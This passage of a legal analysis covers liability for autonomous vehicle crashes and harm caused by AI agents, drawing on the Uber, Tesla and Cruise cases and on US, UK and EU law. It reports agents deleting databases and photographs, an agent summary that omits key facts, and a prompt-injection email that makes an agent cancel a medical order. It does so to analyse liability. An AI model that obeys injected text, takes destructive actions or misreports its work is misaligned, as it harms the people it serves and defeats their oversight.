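The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. Her phone had been streaming a television show for the whole trip, and she had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, questions whether anyone in her position could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. But the NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. The harder part of her job was staying attentive for hours while nothing happened. The NTSB found that research consistently shows people are very bad at this and get worse as the automation becomes more reliable.

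Uber had evidence from its own drivers as well as general research. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it identified 18 safety drivers who had broken its ban on phones, although its managers seldom reviewed the cabin videos. In the autumn of 2017 it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. A jury could find that Uber was careless to rely on one unsupervised person, because that person might stop watching. Under section 34, Vasquez's inattention would then not relieve Uber of liability.

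Factual cause would have been harder to prove. The second crew member used to sit with a laptop, noting unusual events, and might not have seen Herzberg either. But with a colleague beside her, Vasquez probably would not have had a television show playing.

Blaming Vasquez would have done little to help Uber in a civil trial, since Uber would normally be vicariously liable for an employee's carelessness. Blaming Herzberg might have helped more, because she had crossed outside a crosswalk and tests found drugs in her blood that can impair judgment. If a jury had valued the loss at $10 million and put 30% of the fault on her, her family would have recovered $7 million. But Uber could hardly have argued that the crossing was unforeseeable, because its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and it trained its safety drivers to expect jaywalkers.

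Uber settled with the family within eleven days, so no jury heard the case. *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident* (Vanian, 2018) reported that the terms were undisclosed. If the family had gone to trial, they could not have relied on the NTSB's report, because federal law bars its use in suits for damages. They would have needed to prove the same facts through Uber's records and witnesses.

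Polk (2019), a county attorney who reviewed the evidence because the local prosecutor had worked with Uber, found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, but her letter does not explain why. Prosecutors did charge its employee, Vasquez, with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (LAist, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*). Her lawyer argued that without a second employee in the car, it "was not a question of if but when". That is a good argument that Uber was negligent, a question the decision not to prosecute left open.

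### Benavides v. Tesla

A carmaker does not employ its customers, so it is not vicariously liable when they drive badly. The victims in *Benavides v. Tesla* therefore had to show that Tesla was responsible for its own part in a crash that the driver could easily have avoided.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home to Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. Autopilot could steer and keep its distance from other cars, but the driver had to watch the road. McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph, overriding a 45 mph limit. He dropped his phone, reached for it, and went through a stop sign into a parked Chevrolet. The collision pushed the Chevrolet into two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

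These facts come mainly from Judge Beth Bloom's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025), in which she decided which claims could go to trial. The car had detected the stop sign, the Chevrolet and a pedestrian, but it gave no audible warning and did not brake. The parties disagreed about whether McGee's foot on the accelerator had disabled the automatic braking.

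Before the trial, Tesla maintained that the crash "had nothing to do with Tesla's Autopilot technology" and that a distracted driver had caused it (Fortune, 2025). The victims' own experts conceded that McGee might have been reaching for his phone even in a car without Autopilot, that other drivers had run the same stop sign without Autopilot, and that McGee was better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash in the last five seconds.

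The victims argued that Tesla should have designed the car to cope with drivers like McGee. The table pairs their three proposals with the replies available to Tesla. Those replies come from the experts' concessions and from the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which business groups filed in support of Tesla's appeal.

| Missing precaution | How it might have helped | Reply |
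|---|---|---|
| Block Autopilot on roads it was not meant for | McGee would have had to steer for himself | He could still have looked away and accelerated |
| Monitor the driver with a camera | The car could have reacted when he looked down | This was not standard in cars in 2019 |
| Brake for hazards outside the lane | The car could have slowed without him | False alarms could cause rear-end crashes |

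Automatic braking is the most direct answer to the argument about McGee's inattention, because it is meant to work when the driver does nothing. The case for restricting Autopilot by location depends more on guesswork about what McGee would have done without it. But Tesla's manual restricted the steering feature to highways and limited-access roads, and the car still let him use it on a two-lane country road, so it is difficult for Tesla to argue that nobody had thought of the danger of using it there.

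A manufacturer can foresee that some owners will be inattentive, and Tesla also had evidence that McGee in particular was. In three months he had collected 23 "strikeouts", which cut off Autopilot after repeated signs of inattention. He often restored it by pulling over and shifting into park, then back into drive. On the trip that ended in the crash, he had already had one strikeout and was one warning away from another. Tesla recorded this behaviour but did not significantly restrict his use of the feature.

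Judge Bloom let the design and warning claims go to the jury. She dismissed the claims for defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation, according to the defence law firm WSHB. In August 2025 the jury found that the defect and McGee's negligence were both legal causes of the harm, as Hanson Bridgett (2025) reports. It assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) explains that McGee had already settled and was not a defendant. A Florida jury can still assign fault to someone who is not in the case.

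The jury valued the victims' losses at $129 million. Florida generally makes each defendant pay only its own percentage, so Tesla's share was:

33% × $129,000,000 = $42,570,000

Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) puts Tesla's share of the compensatory damages at $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Dividing the fault reduced what Tesla owed by about $86 million, whereas Tesla would have owed nothing if McGee's driving had been ruled a superseding cause.

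In February 2026 Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to reverse the judgment, or at least reduce the punitive award to three times compensatory damages (Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The punitive award would then be about $128 million if the court counts only Tesla's share of the losses. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August.

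The Chamber argues in its brief that the verdict would make manufacturers insurers against harm caused by their most reckless customers and discourage them from adding safety features. It also emphasises that McGee overrode the car's controls and that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash. If that is right, it undermines the claim that the car was defective, but it is weaker evidence that a distracted driver was unforeseeable, because carmakers design driver assistance for people who sometimes fail to pay attention.

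A California appeals court took a similar view of causation in *Ortiz v. Daimler Trucks* (2025). A heavy truck without an optional collision-avoidance system was involved in a crash that killed a woman, and her children sued the manufacturer. The system could have braked if the driver failed to act, so the driver's failure to brake is a weak excuse for leaving it out. The trial judge dismissed the claims on grounds of proximate cause and duty, but the appeals court held that neither supported the dismissal, according to its opinion on FindLaw. Bowman and Brooke's *California Court of Appeal Rules Against Manufacturer on ADAS Claim* (2025) concludes that such claims can now reach a jury in California.

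### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her, then pulled forward about 20 feet with her underneath. She survived. California suspended Cruise's licence to run driverless cars 22 days later, according to Luu's condensed version of a report on the incident by the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

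A court should treat the robotaxi's first impact and its later movement separately. If the first impact was unavoidable, as Cruise says, the victim's claim for the injuries it caused fails because reasonable care would not have prevented them, even though hitting a pedestrian is a foreseeable kind of harm for any car. She could contest Cruise's account by showing that a careful driver would have slowed on seeing the other car hit her.

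The car's later movement is much harder to excuse. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the engineering firm Exponent found the system had failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and been wrong about its own position. According to Cruise, the system treated the collision as a side impact and pulled forward when it should have stayed still.

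That combination of errors concerns only the manner of the harm, even if nobody predicted it. After a car hits a pedestrian, it is foreseeable that she may be under or beside it, so a careful driver stops and checks. There can be good reasons to move a damaged car out of traffic, since another vehicle might run into it, but they are weak when the system has registered a collision with a person and does not know where that person is. Even a side impact with a pedestrian would have been reason enough to wait.

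The other driver's act does not help Cruise much. If Cruise carelessly designed how its cars behave after a collision, the harms that the design should have prevented include dragging a person whom someone else knocked into the road. The hit-and-run driver may also be liable for the dragging, because anyone who knocks a pedestrian into traffic can expect another vehicle to make her injuries worse.

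Dividing the damages would start with what each party caused. Suppose the first driver caused $2 million of harm, the unavoidable robotaxi impact added $1 million, and the dragging added $3 million. Cruise would be liable for some or all of the $3 million and none of the rest. The first driver could be liable for parts of all three amounts. A jury would need to divide the whole loss by fault only if doctors could not tell which event caused which injury.

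### Britain's insurer-first rule

In Britain, the victim of a crash like Cruise's would avoid most of these arguments. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself on a public road, its insurer must compensate the people injured. They have to show that the vehicle at least partly caused the accident, but not that anyone was careless or could have foreseen what the software would do. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer or another driver.

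Foreseeability can still matter in that second dispute, but an insurer can afford experts and wait several years for an answer, while an injured pedestrian often can't do either. A careless victim still receives less in damages, and the insurer could still argue that some of the injuries came entirely from the first car.

The Act covers only vehicles that the government has recognised as able to drive themselves. Autopilot needs a driver to supervise it, so McGee's crash would fall outside the Act, as would the Uber test car's if that car depended on its safety driver in the same way. In Britain, Benavides Leon's family would claim against McGee and his compulsory motor insurer. They would have to prove that he was careless, which would be easy, and the insurer could then seek a contribution from Tesla. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets up a fuller system for authorising self-driving vehicles.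 In 2025 the government planned to have it running in the second half of 2027.

The rule would be hard to copy for software agents without changes. Britain already required drivers to carry insurance, but nobody has to insure a purchasing agent. A car accident is also a fairly well-defined event, whereas an agent may do harm over several weeks through the systems of five companies. The 2018 Act covers injury and some property damage but not pure economic loss, so it would help the kidney patient far more than a business whose agent had signed a ruinous contract.

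### What carries over to software agents

The finding about attention applies equally to people who approve an agent's requests. If a builder's logs show that the office manager approves every request within two seconds, the builder has much the same notice about the manager as Tesla had about McGee.

The San Francisco collision has a close counterpart in software. Suppose an engineer accidentally deletes part of a hospital's patient database, and an agent tries to repair it by restoring an old copy over the records that survived. Although the engineer caused the first loss, the agent's attempted repair caused a second, and a court should consider separately whether the agent's builder ought to have made it stop and ask for help.

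A car at 45 mph cannot wait for its driver to finish thinking, so its designer may have to choose between braking for a false alarm and hitting someone. A purchasing agent can usually wait until morning for a person to respond, which makes a request for approval a more practical precaution than a sudden handover is in a car. A builder will therefore find it harder to justify leaving out the approval request. The extra time also affects the user's share of the fault, because a manager who had eight hours to read a cancellation request has a worse excuse for failing to act than a driver who had two seconds to brake.

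But some agents act too quickly for anyone to intervene. The agent at PocketOS deleted the company's database in nine seconds, and a person watching the screen might not have understood what was happening until the deletion was finished. Unlike a driver, who can see the road, someone supervising an agent may see only a summary that the agent wrote. If the summary omitted the three-week delivery time, the office manager could have read the whole request and still approved it. In that case, the jury should place little or no fault on the manager.

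Drivers also have legal duties that most users of software do not. McGee held a licence, had to obey the stop sign, and admitted that watching for it was his job. No comparable rules define what a competent user of a purchasing agent must check. Until customs or regulations develop, juries will probably disagree more about how much fault to assign to users of agents than to drivers. The vehicle cases also involved deaths and physical injuries, so they offer little help to a claimant whose loss is purely financial.

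### Deliberate misuse

Courts have been more willing to excuse a defendant when the intervening person meant to do harm. In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge* (1910), a railway's tank car derailed and spilled gasoline in a street, and a man struck a match. Kentucky's highest court held that the railway could be liable if he was lighting a cigar, but not if he meant to start a fire. Modern American courts apply this distinction less strictly. A hotel that fails to provide a working lock on a guest's door can be liable when an intruder attacks the guest, because the lock is meant to keep intruders out.

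The UK Taskforce uses its knife comparison mainly for cases of misuse. A knife manufacturer knows that some buyers will stab people but is generally not liable when one does. Freshfields explains that the Taskforce thinks AI developers and deployers will usually be in the same position, except where the AI was obviously dangerous and lacked suitable safeguards, or where the defendant could and should have prevented the misuse.

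English courts have long held people liable for creating a source of danger that a stranger might set off. In *Haynes v Harwood* (1935), a driver left a horse-drawn van unattended in a busy street. A boy threw a stone at the horses, they bolted, and a police officer was hurt stopping them. The van's owner was liable because mischief by a passing child was one of the reasons not to leave horses alone there. In *Begum v Maran* (2021), a worker died in Bangladesh while breaking up an old ship. The Court of Appeal held that a company involved in selling the ship, which was likely to be broken up in dangerous conditions, at least arguably owed him a duty because it had created a source of danger.

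The Taskforce concludes that it is "not impossible" for an AI developer to be liable on this basis, but expects such cases to be rare. The more general-purpose the system, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be. The maker of a program built to break into bank accounts can easily foresee its harmful uses, since it has few innocent ones, but the developer of a general-purpose model that can help with millions of tasks may have no reason to anticipate a particular crime. Restricting the model may also deprive honest users of valuable help, such as with testing their own security. The potential victims are an enormous and indefinite group, which makes English judges reluctant to recognise a duty.

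These are good reasons not to make developers pay for every crime that involves their models. But the argument that there are too many uses to foresee is weak against a developer that has measured how well its model can hack. Its safeguards would be a better defense, since A&O Shearman notes that they may show it took reasonable care.

A&O Shearman also doubts the knife analogy because misuse of an AI model could do far more serious and widespread harm. Control seems an equally important difference. A manufacturer cannot control how a knife is used after selling it, but a developer that runs a model on its own servers can refuse requests, look for suspicious patterns and close accounts. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that handgun makers owed no duty to the victims of shootings, partly because the makers were too remote from the criminals to control them. That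 reasoning is less persuasive for a developer that has suspended a customer twice for attempted hacking and then lets them open a third account.

The knife analogy fits openly released models better, because once anyone can download a model and run it privately, the developer cannot watch for misuse or withdraw access. The claimant would have to argue that the release itself was careless, given what the developer knew about the model's abilities and how easily users could remove its safeguards. Factual cause may also be difficult to prove, because the developer can argue that the criminal would have done the same damage with another free model.

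Criminals can also misuse an agent that belongs to someone else. In a prompt injection attack, they hide instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. Suppose a message that appears to come from the clinic's tubing supplier contains hidden text telling the agent to cancel the real order, and the agent obeys. The attacker did not buy the system from the builder, and nobody at the clinic meant any harm. Here the builder is much more like the owner of the van in *Haynes* than a knife manufacturer, because it set up something powerful that a stranger could easily set off. If the builder gave the agent authority to cancel medical supplies based on an unchecked email, the stranger's malice should not excuse it.

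## When an unanticipated action counts as a product defect

The kidney patient could also bring a product liability claim against the company that built the purchasing system. Such liability is nominally strict, but in much of the United States a claimant who blames a product's design must still show that the danger was foreseeable.

Foreseeability does not matter for a manufacturing defect, where one unit differs from its intended design, like a bottle with a hairline crack. But if an agent deletes files without permission, courts will probably treat the flaw as a matter of design, because every customer's agent runs on the same model and so has the same flaw. A claimant might still argue that the agent differs from its intended design, since nobody at the developer wanted it to delete files without permission.

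### Tests for a defective design

Suppose a retired teacher asks an AI agent to free up space on her laptop. The agent permanently deletes fifteen years of family photographs, then empties the online folder that held the copies. An American court might not treat the loss of the photographs as property damage, but assume for now that it would.

The American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement of product liability law sets out a "risk-utility" test in section 2(b). A design is defective if a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced the product's "foreseeable risks of harm", and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. As the alternative, the teacher could propose an agent that keeps deleted files recoverable for 30 days. Suppose the extra storage costs $1 per customer a year, one customer in 2,000 loses irreplaceable files each year, and the loss is worth $5,000. The alternative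 design would then cost $1 and prevent $2.50 of expected harm per customer each year, so the teacher should win.

This test is very close to Judge Hand's calculation, and critics reasonably describe it as negligence under another name. One difference is that a shop can also be liable merely for selling the defective product.

The Restatement's comments treat foreseeability as a minor obstacle in cases about machines, because experts usually know how a machine can hurt people in ordinary use, but they exclude liability for a reaction to a new drug that nobody could have foreseen. The comparison with machines is better for the teacher's photographs, because software that has permission to delete files can obviously delete the wrong ones, even if the reason is obscure. Developers will prefer the comparison with drugs, since nobody fully understands why a language model does what it does.

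Under the older consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it was more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect, regardless of what the developer could have foreseen. Florida's Supreme Court endorsed this test in 2015, and several important AI cases, including *Benavides v. Tesla*, come from Florida. The teacher has a strong claim under this test, because few people who ask for more disk space expect to lose the only copies of their files.

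Users' expectations are a poor guide when the product is complicated. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), California's Supreme Court limited the consumer expectations test to failures that people can judge from everyday experience. Expectations can also fall as failures become familiar. After enough stories about agents deleting databases, a developer could argue that everybody knows agents do this, and the industry would then benefit from its past failures. That argument is weaker against the kidney patient, who never chose to use an agent. California's Supreme Court held in *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969) that bystanders deserve at least as much protection as buyers, because they have no chance to inspect the product.

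California also has a test more generous to claimants than the Restatement's. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury may use hindsight, which *Roe* forbids in negligence cases.

| Test | What the teacher must prove | Must the risk have been foreseeable? |
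|---|---|---|
| Restatement, section 2(b) | A reasonable alternative design would have saved the photographs, and the agent was not reasonably safe without it | Yes |
| California's risk-benefit test | The design caused the loss, after which the developer must justify the design | In principle, no |
| Consumer expectations | The agent was less safe than an ordinary user would expect | No, but she must have used it in a foreseeable way |

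Language models make alternative designs harder to identify. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) points out that no programmer writes a model's specific outputs, so there may be no line of code that a claimant can propose changing. It quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writing in 2025 that "we have no idea, at a specific or precise level," why a model makes its choices.

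As in negligence, the teacher can avoid this problem by blaming a missing safeguard outside the model, such as the 30-day recovery period. A claimant who blames something only training could change, such as a chatbot's tendency to flatter its users, needs experts to show that different training would have produced a safer model that was still useful.

### The Toyota litigation

Some software failures leave no trace, so claimants sometimes have to prove a defect without reproducing the failure. The best-known examples are two lawsuits over Toyota cars that accelerated by themselves.

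In September 2007 Jean Bookout was leaving an Oklahoma highway in her 2005 Camry when it would not slow down. She pulled the parking brake, which left a skid mark about 150 feet long, but the car hit an embankment. The crash injured her and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Toyota argued that Bookout had pressed the wrong pedal.

Michael Barr, a software expert who testified for the victims, had examined Toyota's source code. He told the jury that corrupted memory could stop a software task that controlled the throttle, leaving the throttle open, and that some safety checks depended on the same task. Tests in which engineers stopped the task in other Camrys supported his account. But he could not show that the memory in Bookout's car had been corrupted on the day of the crash.

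In October 2013 the jury in *Bookout v. Toyota* awarded $3 million and found that Toyota had acted with reckless disregard for others. The company settled before the jury could consider punitive damages.

Earlier that month, James Selna, a federal judge in California, had considered the same problem in a case about another 2005 Camry, which Ida St. John had crashed in Georgia. Her experts could not identify the precise software defect or find any physical trace of it. Applying Georgia law, Selna let the case proceed because a jury could infer a defect from circumstantial evidence. Toyota soon began settling hundreds of similar claims.

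These cases help claimants but establish little, because one was a jury verdict that no appeal court reviewed and the other was a ruling before trial. NASA investigators had reported in 2011 that they found no electronic cause for large unintended throttle openings, and drivers do sometimes press the wrong pedal. But Bookout's lawyers had more than an unexplained crash, because Barr described a specific way the software could fail and the safeguards that should have prevented it.

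A claimant against an agent's developer should aim for the same combination. The task is easier in one respect, because the agent may have left a log of its actions and experts can run the same model again.

### Malfunctions in systems whose outputs vary

Most American states let a claimant prove that a product was defective without identifying the specific defect, under the malfunction doctrine. Section 3 of the product liability Restatement requires that the incident be of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and that other causes not fully explain it. In *Speller v. Sears* (2003), a woman died in a house fire that her family blamed on a refrigerator's wiring. Sears argued that the fire started with grease on the stove. New York's highest court let the family go to trial because their experts had offered enough evidence to rule out the stove.

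A malfunction is harder to identify in an agent than in a refrigerator that catches fire, because an agent may respond differently each time it receives the same instruction, and many of those responses may be acceptable. Suppose the teacher's experts run the agent 1,000 times on a copy of her laptop. It deletes the photographs in 12 runs and only temporary files in the other 988. The developer could argue that the agent is working as designed, since some variation is unavoidable in a language model.

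That argument should fail in the case of the photographs. A refrigerator that caught fire in 12 kitchens out of 1,000 would be defective. The 988 good runs suggest that the task did not require deleting anything valuable. The 12 bad runs also show that the failure can happen without a mistake by the teacher, which helps rule out other causes.

The doctrine works less well for judgment calls. If a travel agent program books a flight with a 50-minute connection and the customer misses the connection, the program may have made a reasonable choice that turned out badly. The clinic's agent falls between these examples. Cancelling the tubing contract looks like a malfunction, but the manager's vague instruction or a wrong stock figure might explain it, so the patient should not rely on this doctrine alone.

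Experts can repeat the test only if the same version of the model still exists. Developers regularly retire old models, so a claimant should quickly ask the developer to preserve the model, the standing instructions and the tool settings.

### Whether an agent is a product

These tests apply only if the agent is a product. American courts have generally refused to treat ideas and information as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who relied on a mushroom encyclopedia ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the book's contents were not a product, but suggested that software might be one if it failed to produce the result it was designed for.

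The leading decision on AI is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app in which people talk to fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The company argued that its app was a service and that product liability law does not cover ideas. According to Rinkerman's *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (2026), Judge Anne Conway treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it.

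Conway also let Garcia proceed against Google as a component maker, because Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology and helped integrate its models into the app. That reasoning could apply to a model developer that works closely with a system builder. It applies less readily to a developer that only sells access to a general-purpose model, unless the model itself is defective.

Conway was ruling on whether the complaint could go forward, so she did not decide whether the app was defective or had caused the death. She was also not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. She refused to let the defendants appeal early, and Rinkerman notes that the parties announced a settlement on 7 January 2026. As a result, no appeals court will review her reasoning in that case.

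Claimants in twelve California lawsuits against OpenAI allege that ChatGPT harmed users psychologically, in some cases contributing to their deaths. They blame design features such as its persistent memory, humanlike manner and tendency to affirm what users feel. In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to coordinate the cases, which raise many of the same issues, and recommended San Francisco as the site (Superior Court of California, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). He paused the cases until a coordination judge was assigned. OpenAI had supported coordination, while two claimants opposed it.

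In May the main legal questions were still unresolved. OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its filings, the National Law Review reports. The company may also rely on section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from claims over content that other people publish. Social media companies have had mixed results arguing that their platforms are services. In 2023, one California judge held that Facebook was more like a service, while a federal judge considered each challenged feature separately.

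The feature-by-feature approach would suit agents well. A court would only have to decide whether an agent's file-deletion tool or approval step resembles part of a product, not what an agent is in general. Claimants would also have an easier argument than Garcia had, because the agent deleted the teacher's photographs rather than telling her something harmful. A deletion is hard to describe as protected speech or as another person's content.

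### The AI LEAD Act

Congress could settle the question by statute. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and create a federal product liability claim against their developers. A deployer that substantially modified or intentionally misused a system could be liable in the developer's place. The bill's definition of harm includes financial injury, so it would help some people whom the economic loss rule leaves without a claim.

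The bill's design-defect provision, like the Restatement, refers to foreseeable risks and a reasonable alternative design. The bill would therefore end the argument over whether an agent is a product, but not the one over foreseeability. The Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee, and in the autumn of 2026 members of Congress were still proposing new bills on who should pay for harm by AI agents.

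Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, opposes technology-specific statutes of this kind. He argues that legislators can't predict how a technology will develop, that large companies will shape the rules to suit themselves, and that general tort law already works. His objection is weaker against the AI LEAD Act than against most AI bills, because the Act would mainly apply general product law to AI. But a detailed federal definition of an AI system could become outdated, and judges are already reaching a similar result without one.

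### The European Union's new directive

European law will soon make it much clearer what counts as a product. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) counts software as a product and applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. Recitals explain a directive's articles but cannot override them. Recital 13 of the adopted text, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), includes software that customers use through the cloud and treats AI providers as manufacturers, though information is still not a product.

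A company that sells someone else's agent under its own brand also counts as the manufacturer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that such a company will be liable without fault for injuries to people, but not for money the agent loses. A business that only uses an agent is normally outside the rules. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) gives the example of a tax adviser who drafts letters with ChatGPT. But the definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, so a private hospital that built its own agent could be liable to a patient the agent injured.

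A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. This test resembles the consumer-expectations test, but it depends on what the public is entitled to expect. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a developer could not defeat the teacher's claim by listing accidental deletion among a hundred possible side effects. The court must consider reasonably foreseeable use, which can include a user's lapse of concentration, but the teacher does not have to prove that anyone could have foreseen the defect.

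Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release. Under Recital 32, liability for the harm stays with the manufacturer if it gave its product "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour". This is the closest any of these rules comes to rejecting the excuse that an agent's action was unanticipated. It is unclear whether it covers most agents, because the sentence follows a passage about products that learn or gain features after release, and the model inside most agents stays the same between updates. A developer could argue that its agent always had the tendency to delete photographs and so never developed it, but the developer would then be admitting that the flaw was there from the beginning.

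A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it released the product. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software or missing safety updates within its control. Control includes the ability to supply updates, so most agent developers retain control for as long as they support the product. If an update or continued learning substantially changes an agent, the law treats the changed version as a new product. An agent launched in November 2026 could therefore come under the new rules after a substantial change in 2027.

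The patient could sue both the system builder and, as the maker of a component, the model developer. The developer would avoid liability if it proved that the defect came from the design of the builder's system, for example because the builder left out a confirmation step. The office manager's careless click would not reduce what either company owed the patient.

### Proving a defect under the directive

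The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But if she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. The court must also presume some facts in her favour, although the manufacturer can rebut each presumption.

| What has happened | What the court presumes | Example |
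|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence | A defect | The developer withholds the agent's logs |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this harm | A defect | The agent lacks logging that the law requires |
| The product obviously malfunctions in foreseeable use | A defect | The agent deletes photographs when told to delete temporary files |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of the defect | Causation | Files disappear from an agent without a working approval step |
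| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, causation or both | Proving the claim would require explaining how the model works |

The presumption for cases where proof is excessively difficult is the most important one for AI. Recital 48 of the EU directive lists machine learning as a source of complexity, and adds that a claimant need not explain an AI system's characteristics to show that proof is difficult. She must still show that a defect was likely. How much this helps will vary by country. German courts normally require a judge to be convinced of a fact, so having to prove only that a defect was likely would help claimants considerably. Irish courts already decide civil cases on the balance of probabilities, and it is unclear how much less proof they would accept.

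### The development-risk defence

A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge could not have revealed the defect. This development-risk defence makes foreseeability relevant again, but on much worse terms for the manufacturer than in an American design claim. The manufacturer has the burden of proof, and the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, regardless of what its own engineers knew.

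Knowledge may be public without being accessible. In a 1997 case about Britain's version of the defence, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice gave the example of research published only in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal, which a European manufacturer could not reasonably be expected to find. Ignorance of an English-language paper posted online by a rival laboratory would be much harder to excuse.

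The date at which knowledge is assessed also matters. Suppose an agent goes on sale in January 2027, and in March a university publishes a test showing that agents of this kind empty backup folders when a disk is nearly full. The developer could fix the problem with an update but doesn't, and in June the agent deletes the teacher's photographs. The article refers to knowledge when the product reached the market "or" while the manufacturer controlled it, and a developer might read this as allowing it to choose January, before the test was published. Recital 52 mentions only the period of control. Assessing knowledge over that period is the better reading, because otherwise a developer could ignore everything it learned after launch.

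Developers may also argue that they knew agents sometimes fail but could not have found this particular failure. An English court rejected a similar argument under the previous directive in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001). Patients had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood was infected, but for several years no test could identify which bags. The judge held that the defence did not cover a known risk, even if nobody could detect it in a particular bag. If courts in the EU take the same approach, the defence will rarely protect the developer of an agent that deletes files, since that risk is well known. It might still protect a developer whose agent caused a kind of harm that no researcher had described.

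Countries can keep existing rules that exclude the defence, and can add new exclusions for particular kinds of product if these serve the public interest and are proportionate. Finland and Luxembourg did not allow the defence under the previous directive. A government worried about undetectable failures could try to exclude it for AI agents.

### The kinds of damage the directive covers

Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive. It covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data. Property is excluded if the owner uses it exclusively for work, while data is excluded if it is used for work at all.

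If a defective agent ruins a laptop that the teacher uses for both tutoring and family photographs, she can claim for the laptop, but she can't claim for a folder it deletes if she used that folder for both purposes. The European Parliament and Council explain in recital 22 that they excluded such data to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits. She also has no material loss to claim if she can restore the photographs from a backup at no cost.

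The directive also excludes pure economic loss. If an agent empties someone's bank account through a bad trade, that person can't claim under the directive, although they may have a claim in contract or negligence. The new rules are therefore much better for the kidney patient than for most of the people and businesses that agents are likely to harm financially.

### National laws in December 2026

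EU countries must change their own laws by 9 December 2026. Germany's parliament passed its version in October, which Nicolas (2026) describes in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* as the first comprehensive revision of German product liability law since 1989. Austria's justice ministry had published a draft, but on 4 December Januschewsky could find no government bill before parliament. Earlier in the year, Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive a member state progress report* found that many countries were making no progress and that some published drafts already differed from one another.

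A late national law matters because one private party generally cannot sue another under a directive alone. An Austrian court would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, and the state might have to compensate people harmed by the delay, but a clear national statute would be more useful to an injured person.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive and British law

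The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have helped people bring fault-based claims, including against deployers, by making evidence easier to obtain and letting courts presume in some cases that a defendant's fault had led to the AI's output. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law.

In October 2026, members of the European Parliament disagreed about reviving it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that socialist and Green members called for a new liability act, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari argued that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. But the AI Act regulates companies and does not give injured people a general right to compensation. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants the new act to cover testing and development. That would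 matter for incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, where the victim was a company and the agents were not on sale.

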